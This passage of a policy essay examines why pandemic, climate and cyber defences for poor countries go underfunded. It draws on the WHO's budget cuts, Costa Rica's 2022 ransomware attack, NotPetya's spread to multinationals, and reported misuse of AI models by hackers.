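The order blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, but it also objected that the United States pays too much relative to its main rival. China has about four times as many people and, according to the order, pays the WHO nearly 90% less. It is hard to say whether this was the real motive, since the administration has cut many kinds of foreign spending that have nothing to do with China.

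The United States had given the WHO $1.28 billion in 2022–23, more than any other state. With that money gone and other donors cutting back, members reduced the planned core budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. They also agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20%, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years.

China's promise shows that rivalry can attract money as well as drive it away, because a state may pay to take a place that its rival has left. But China promised $100 million a year, compared with about $640 million a year from the United States, so a state can apparently buy influence for less than it would take to replace its rival's funding.

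### Panic and neglect

Health experts describe preparedness funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an emergency and lose interest afterwards. The panel's 2025 study cites estimates by the OECD, the WHO and the World Bank that show the first half of the cycle. Global spending on preparing for and responding to pandemics was $113 billion in 2016 and stayed just over $100 billion a year until 2020. It then jumped to $267 billion in 2021 and fell to $230 billion in 2022.

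The series stops there, so it is not known how far spending has fallen since. The totals also hide large differences between countries. In 2022 rich countries spent $122 per person and low-income countries spent $3.50. Foreign money supplied 78% of the spending in low-income countries. Decisions by a few donor governments could therefore cause much of the world to neglect preparedness again.

Those decisions point to less funding. Cullinan (2026), in *Financial Boost For Global Health On Sidelines Of UN General Assembly*, cites a projection that health aid in 2030 will be over 25% lower than in 2024. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which raised money successfully for two decades, is $5 billion short. France, its second-largest traditional donor, cut its €1.6 billion contribution by 58%, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France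 Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*.

CEPI, the vaccine coalition, has had similar trouble. It sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 strategy and raised about $1.5 billion at its main pledging summit in March 2022, when the pandemic was still fresh. Britain promised £160 million that year, and in September 2026 it offered up to £100 million for the next strategy. At the same time it announced £78 million for the response to an Ebola outbreak, so one current emergency got nearly as much as several years of vaccine research.

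Forgetfulness explains only part of this. France said it had to control its budget deficit, yet it and the other NATO members have agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of their economic output. In 2021 remarks published by the Harvard Kennedy School, Larry Summers, who co-chaired the G20 panel, predicted that most people's security would soon depend more on meeting common threats than on resisting adversaries. Governments have since budgeted as if the opposite were true. Rivalry may have done its greatest damage by making weapons seem more urgent than laboratories, without any state trying to deny a rival protection.

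Neglect between crises also delays emergency funding when the next one begins. The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. A month later, the WHO and UN emergency funds had allocated a combined $23.9 million, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fixing the Broken Pandemic Financing System*. The World Bank had created an insurance scheme to fund pandemic responses after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. It paid out $196 million in April, after the virus had reached nearly every country.

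The panel had hoped governments would bring costed plans and new money to a UN meeting on pandemics in September 2026. Leaders there renewed their commitment to preparedness and stressed the need for sustained investment, according to the WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). Similar commitments in 2022 produced a fund with less than a tenth of the money its designers had in mind.

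### Money for AI-enabled biological threats

The 2025 study warns that AI, together with DNA synthesis and gene editing, has made it easier to engineer a pathogen. None of its spending benchmarks includes a specific amount for engineered pathogens. The closest is a proposal that the G20 and other richer countries spend 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security budgets on biosecurity, disease surveillance and rapid vaccine development. This would raise $12 billion to $25 billion a year, which is comparable to the original $15 billion.

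Defence budgets are an attractive source of money because they are growing while aid is shrinking. But the panel admits that five years of appeals to security ministries have produced little. A defence ministry might also spend the money on vaccines for its own soldiers and citizens, as Barrett's theory of bioterrorism predicts, unless the rules set aside a share for work abroad.

Some existing funding improves AI resilience even though it isn't labelled as AI spending. The Pandemic Fund pays for laboratories and staff that can detect any disease, and a laboratory that can recognise an unfamiliar natural virus has a better chance of recognising an engineered one. DNA screening would need another source of money because the fund concentrates on surveillance, laboratories and health workers. AI companies' biodefence programmes meet a little of this need.

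### What carries over to cyber defence and biosecurity

Short attention and tight budgets account for most of the shortfall in pandemic finance. Donors pledged to the Pandemic Fund when they were frightened, and many then turned to other things. Reluctance to make a rival's citizens safer was not why they held back. Rivalry mattered more in particular American decisions, such as staying out of COVAX in 2020.

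Attention to biosecurity against AI-enabled attacks will probably fade in the same way, since years may pass between serious outbreaks. The remedy is to get commitments signed while people are still afraid. About a third of the Pandemic Fund's pledges were still unsigned in July 2025, more than two years after it opened. Legally binding pledges, like those behind Gavi's bonds, would have secured that money before attention faded.

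Ministers and insurers are less likely to forget about cyber defence than about pandemic preparedness, because criminals attack hospitals every week. Rivalry between states is the larger danger to cyber defence, because spies can use unfixed flaws in a rival's systems, whereas no state gained an advantage from a slow outbreak warning in Africa.

COVAX's difficulties could easily recur with the people and equipment needed after an attack, though not with software patches, which cannot run short. If several countries lost parts of their grids in the same week, states with existing contracts would get the spare transformers and repair crews first, and a fund that began buying that week would be served last. The fund would have to buy a place in the queue beforehand, or pay for transformers and crews that nobody else had reserved.

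When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries responded by banning its travellers. The G20 panel now wants development banks and philanthropists to compensate countries that lose money by reporting an outbreak quickly. A utility or hospital that reports an AI-enabled attack faces a similar penalty, since it may lose customers and perhaps be sued. Compensating the first few victims to report would cost very little compared with the damage from attacks elsewhere that an early warning could prevent.

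## What happens if shared protection goes unfunded

Donors have given far less for climate adaptation and pandemic preparedness than planners asked for, and AI resilience may be underfunded too. Whether a state should regret refusing to pay depends on how much damage follows and how much of it reaches that state. Suppose a dollar spent on protecting poor countries prevents $5 of damage. Donors who count only their own losses break even as a group if a fifth of that damage would have reached them, and get nothing back for their dollar if all of it would have stayed in the poor countries.

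### Why protecting rich countries is not enough

Resilience depends on institutions that many countries lack. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation requires organisations with the skill, money and authority to respond to AI risks. A country needs engineers who can secure a hospital's network, or enough money to hire a firm that can. It needs clinics and supply chains that keep working during a quarantine, and officials who can quickly reach an AI company when its model causes trouble. These things take years to build, and war or poverty makes that harder. A country with few electrical engineers will take longer to restore power after an attack on its grid.

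If a developer publishes an AI model that is good at hacking, attackers could use it against hospitals anywhere, including those with no defences. Strong protection in rich states, such as secure hospitals in the United States, therefore doesn't justify careless release. This argument applies less to India, which has many engineers, than to the Democratic Republic of Congo.

There are three common replies: that some measures are easy, that others are easy to copy, and that poor countries can buy the rest.

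One or two simple measures, adopted worldwide as airport security checks were after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could provide most of the protection needed against ordinary crime using AI, but not against the worst dangers. Offline backups come closest to such a measure. They are cheap and let a hospital recover from ransomware without paying, but they would do nothing against a new virus and little for a power station with wrecked machinery.

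A software fix or a method for restarting a grid costs almost nothing to copy once somebody has developed it. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor, made this point about knowledge in general at a 2025 discussion (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies*, 2025). Copying eases the funding problem for best-shot goods such as finding software flaws, where one successful effort can serve everyone. But a country that copies a method for testing sewage still needs people to collect the samples.

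Countries can buy security as a service from companies, which reduces their need for local experts, but they need money to do so. *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank study (Vergara Cobos, 2024), reports that the Canadian and American governments each spend more than $30 per person a year on cybersecurity, while India's and Mexico's spend less than $1. Malawi, with about 21 million people, would need some $630 million a year to spend $30 per person, or roughly 5% of its economic output. Somebody would still have to pay for Malawi's protection even though it could manage with less, since it has fewer computers to protect.

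### Harm that stays local

Most of the harm from an attack probably stays in the country attacked, because the systems that fail mainly serve people who live there. Costa Rica is the best-measured example. On 17 April 2022 Conti, a pro-Russian criminal gang, began a ransomware attack on the government and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. Public employees went unpaid, trade halted and clinics cancelled thousands of appointments, costing roughly $30 million a day, according to AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*. A second gang, Hive, hit the social security fund at the end of May.

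Vergara Cobos's study puts the total cost at 2.4% of a year's GDP, or about $1.7 billion. This matches eight weeks of losses at $30 million a day, though the two estimates may share a source. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* gives the loss as "up to" 2.4%, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

The United States, Israel and Spain helped Costa Rica recover, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders (Zerbe, *Costa Rica ransomware attack*, 2022). Police in Europe and the United States shut Hive down in January 2023, which protected its potential victims everywhere. Two months later, the United States promised Costa Rica $25 million for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023).

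If the centre had existed in 2022 and shortened the disruption by a single day, it would have saved more than it cost. But Costa Ricans would have received nearly all of that saving, so an American government acting only in its own interest had little reason to pay in advance. Ram Mohan, an internet-security specialist on the 2025 panel, observed that preparation attracts less funding than a crisis does. Luis Adrián Salazar, a former Costa Rican technology minister, told the panel that the governments of poor countries are thinking about poverty and access to water, not AI.

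Costa Rica was attacked before today's AI models existed. The best recent evidence of AI's role in such attacks comes from Africa. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking hackers used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. According to CyberScoop, the group also broke into a government agency in North Africa and stole more than 300,000 identity records and registry entries for more than 500,000 companies. Criminals can use such records for fraud for years, so the final cost will be hard to establish.

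The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) notes that about 45 African governments now run digital public services. South Africa, one of the continent's leaders in AI, promised a state cybersecurity coordination centre a decade ago and still doesn't have one. The institute also describes the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to profile opposition figures in Mali. Donors who give security tools to governments also need to consider the risk that the tools will be used this way.

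Recorded cybercrime losses in Africa have risen from $192 million to $484 million since 2024, and INTERPOL links AI to more than half of cases. These figures are rough because INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey that only 36 of 49 countries answered, and better reporting may explain part of the increase. The recorded loss comes to less than a dollar for each of Africa's 570 million internet users, while the Costa Rican attack cost over $300 per resident. One successful attack on a government may therefore do more damage than years of ordinary fraud.

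Vergara Cobos offers some evidence that weak protection leads to more harm. Between 2014 and 2023, disclosed incidents more than tripled in countries that started with weak cybersecurity commitments and doubled in those that started with strong ones. The study also estimates that a developing country could raise its GDP per person by 1.5% by cutting its major incidents over a decade from about 50 to seven. However, countries with good security are often well governed in other ways, so security may explain only part of these results.

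### Harm that spreads back

The 2017 attack known as NotPetya shows how damage can leave the country where it began. It worked in five steps:

1. Russian military intelligence planted a hidden entrance in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used for their taxes.
2. On 27 June the attackers used it to release a program that scrambled data. It displayed a ransom demand, but they had kept no keys with which to restore the data.
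3. The program entered other computers with the same leaked NSA tool as WannaCry. Many companies still had not installed Microsoft's fix.
4. On each infected machine, the program searched the memory for passwords and used them to enter computers that did have the fix.
5. Multinational companies' Ukrainian offices passed the infection to the rest of their networks.

The fourth step made each company's network a weakest-link good.

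*Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), identified eight large listed companies that the NotPetya cyberattack hit directly.

| Company | Home country | Reported cost | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | United States | $670 million | Drug production and sales stopped, including some vaccines |
| FedEx | United States | $400 million | European deliveries and invoices were still late six weeks afterwards |
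| Maersk | Denmark | $300 million | Port terminals stopped, and staff reinstalled 45,000 computers |
| Mondelez | United States | $180 million | Food deliveries failed |
| Reckitt Benckiser | United Kingdom | $117 million | Production and shipping halted at several sites |
| Nuance | United States | $92 million | Hospitals lost a transcription service |
| Beiersdorf | Germany | $43 million | Offices lost email for days |
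| WPP | United Kingdom | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully connected |

These eight companies lost about $1.8 billion, nearly three-quarters of it at American firms. Their customers around the world lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers.

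Suppose foreign governments had spent $50 million a year on securing Ukrainian software companies. These losses alone would have justified the cost if the programme had reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by only about half a percentage point. This is a strong argument for paying to protect suppliers of widely used software, even in a country that is not an important market.

NotPetya is weaker evidence about underfunding in general. The attackers worked for a powerful state and might have found another way in. The multinationals could also have limited the damage by maintaining their own computers better. NotPetya was the most damaging cyberattack in history when Crosignani and colleagues studied it, so it isn't representative of other attacks. Their figures also exclude firms in Ukraine, so they can't show what share of the total damage crossed the border.

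Harm could also spread through banks. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that AI can find flaws in software that many banks share, which could let attackers strike those banks at the same time. Extreme losses could leave banks short of funds, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. The IMF adds that developing economies may suffer disproportionately, because attackers look for weaker defences.

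Banks in poorer countries depend on the same global software as everyone else but may install fixes later, according to the staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). These banks also buy more custom-made programs from small vendors, which take longer to fix them.

The IMF's mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that a crisis would start in a poor country. The two recent payment-system failures that Adrian and colleagues cite occurred at the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, and neither was a cyberattack. A small country's bank can also fail without endangering banks elsewhere, unless attackers use its connections to reach them or investors begin to doubt other banks that run the same software.

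Disease can spread back to donor countries even when computers and banks are secure. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013, but laboratories did not identify the virus until March 2014. It killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, while doctors in Europe and the United States diagnosed only a handful of cases. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, whereas COVID-19 spreads through the air and reached almost every country within months. An attacker able to choose a pathogen might well choose an airborne one, and late detection abroad would then be far more dangerous to donors than it was with Ebola.

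### Dependence on American or Chinese protection

A country that can't defend itself may turn to a stronger state. Philipp Grabensee, a lawyer on the 2025 panel, advised developing countries to do this quickly. According to Digital Watch, he argued that only the United States and China had the necessary language models, so other governments should offer something in exchange for access. He overlooked open-weight models, which reduce this dependence even though they lag behind the leading models.

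Help on these terms goes to the donor's allies. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) describes the grant as a precedent for helping allies under attack from foreign adversaries, and mentions another $50 million for Albania after an attack linked to Iran. The Costa Rican government believed the gangs had targeted it for supporting Ukraine. A country on bad terms with Washington would be unlikely to get the same help, even if its hospitals were poorly defended.

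Dependence can also grow without any formal deal. For example, banks in a poor country might build a shared payment system, then give up on it because criminals rob it so often. A foreign company could then sell them a finished system with AI protection. Payments would become safer, but local engineers would never learn to build or defend such a system, and the company could later raise its price or withdraw the service.

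Some writers expect dependence to go much further. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* warns that these countries may be unable to reverse a decision to rely on American or Chinese models. It draws a parallel with Guatemala, where the United Fruit Company's land holdings contributed to a coup. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that countries without leading AI of their own could permanently lose economic and political bargaining power if AI keeps advancing and American developers collect most of the gains.

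These are forecasts, and two American grants are a small sample. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off its best models is the clearest evidence that dependence is risky. Foreign customers lost access for more than two weeks because of a decision they had no say in.

Great powers have a selfish reason to pay for other countries' protection, since a country that depends on a donor gives it influence that it would not get from a pooled fund. Competition for influence could increase total aid, but most of it would go to countries with something to offer, such as a port, a mine or a vote at the UN. Recipients can reduce their dependence by asking for training as well as software. For example, if Costa Ricans can run the new centre themselves, they will still have it after the American money runs out.

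### Tighter limits on AI for everyone

Weak defences in some countries could also affect people who never suffer an attack. If a published model helps criminals shut down hospitals across several poor countries, its developer may delay the next release or restrict who can use it, and governments may demand the same. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that neglecting resilience will increase the pressure for such restrictions, and attacks abroad could add to that pressure.

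Suppose a new model would bring its users $50 billion of benefits a year. Delaying its release by six months would cost them $25 billion. Spending $3 billion on resilience would be worthwhile if it let the developer release the model 22 days sooner. Most of these users live in rich countries, and the developer loses sales during a delay, so both the users and the developer would have a selfish reason to protect a clinic in Malawi.

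There is little evidence that governments will tighten access to AI models if nobody funds shared defences. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it cited the risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence, not weak defences in poor countries. Governments rarely consider foreign hospitals when they regulate their own companies, and an attack that harms only foreigners may not change that. Adrian and colleagues argue that limiting access to a few tools cannot be enough, because dangerous capabilities will spread anyway. That is a reason to fund defences, but it doesn't show that governments would otherwise tighten access.

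### Reasons for less concern

Poor countries have fewer computers to attack. Vergara Cobos and other World Bank researchers used AI to search news articles in 98 languages and found more than 30,000 disclosed cyber incidents over a decade. Developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people but had only about 30% of the incidents, so rich countries had over ten times as many per person.

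The true difference is probably smaller. The study estimates that over 40% of incidents go unreported, and raises the concern that private companies in developing countries often have no duty to disclose them. Disclosed incidents grew by 37% a year in upper-middle-income countries, compared with 22% in rich countries and 17% in lower-middle-income ones. The countries most at risk may therefore be those that, like Costa Rica, moved their services online faster than they learned to protect them. Keeping records on paper makes a country less vulnerable to hackers, but does not protect it from a new disease.

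Many defences reach poor countries without aid. When Microsoft or Google repairs a program, customers in Lilongwe can get the update on the same day as those in London, and many phones install it automatically. These updates protect many people at no cost to their governments, but they do not help with custom-made programs or machines that nobody maintains. Adrian and colleagues note, however, that AI is less effective at attacking custom-made software.

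AI may also make good defence cheap. Mohan argued on the 2025 panel that developing economies could overtake some richer ones in cyberdefence, because it depends mainly on knowledge and skills. Low-income countries improved their cybersecurity commitments the most between 2020 and 2024, according to Vergara Cobos, though making commitments is easier than fixing systems. Christopher Painter, a former American cyber diplomat on the same panel, worried that excitement about AI would distract from basics that many countries still lack, such as a national emergency response team.

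Having few skilled criminals of its own also does little to protect a country. The gangs that attacked Costa Rica were foreign, as were the hackers who stole the North African identity records.

### Data that would settle the matter

Much of this disagreement persists because nobody has measured the right things by country income. Four measurements would help most.

| Measurement | Result that favours shared funding | Result that favours leaving it to each country |
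|---|---|---|
| Time until half of vulnerable computers have a new fix | Poor countries take months longer | Poor countries take a few days longer |
| Time from the first infection to the first report of an outbreak | Much longer in poor countries | Similar everywhere |
| Share of damage from attacks that begin in poor countries but falls on rich ones | A fifth or more | Close to zero |
| Total loss per attack, including attacks that victims conceal | Large compared with the cost of prevention | Small compared with the cost of prevention |

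Patching delays would be the easiest to measure. Shadowserver's internet scans already provide much of the raw data. Researchers could pick a few serious flaws, count the machines still exposed each day after the fix appears, and compare countries by income. The scans would miss computers that are not visible from the internet, including many inside hospitals, so researchers would also need to inspect a sample of those.

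Outbreak detection is harder to measure because investigators have to work out afterwards when the first person fell ill. They would also need to compare similar diseases, since laboratories recognise cholera more easily than a new virus. For every outbreak, health ministries could publish the dates of the first illness, the first laboratory result and the first international warning. These dates would show whether a country needed more clinics, faster laboratories or greater willingness to report bad news.

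For selfish donors, the most important figure is the share of damage that would reach them, which is also the hardest to estimate. Investigators would have to trace how each attack spread and add up losses in every country it reached, as Crosignani and colleagues did for companies outside Ukraine. The table's break-even share of one-fifth assumes that a dollar of protection prevents $5 of damage. If it prevents $20, the break-even share falls to one-twentieth.
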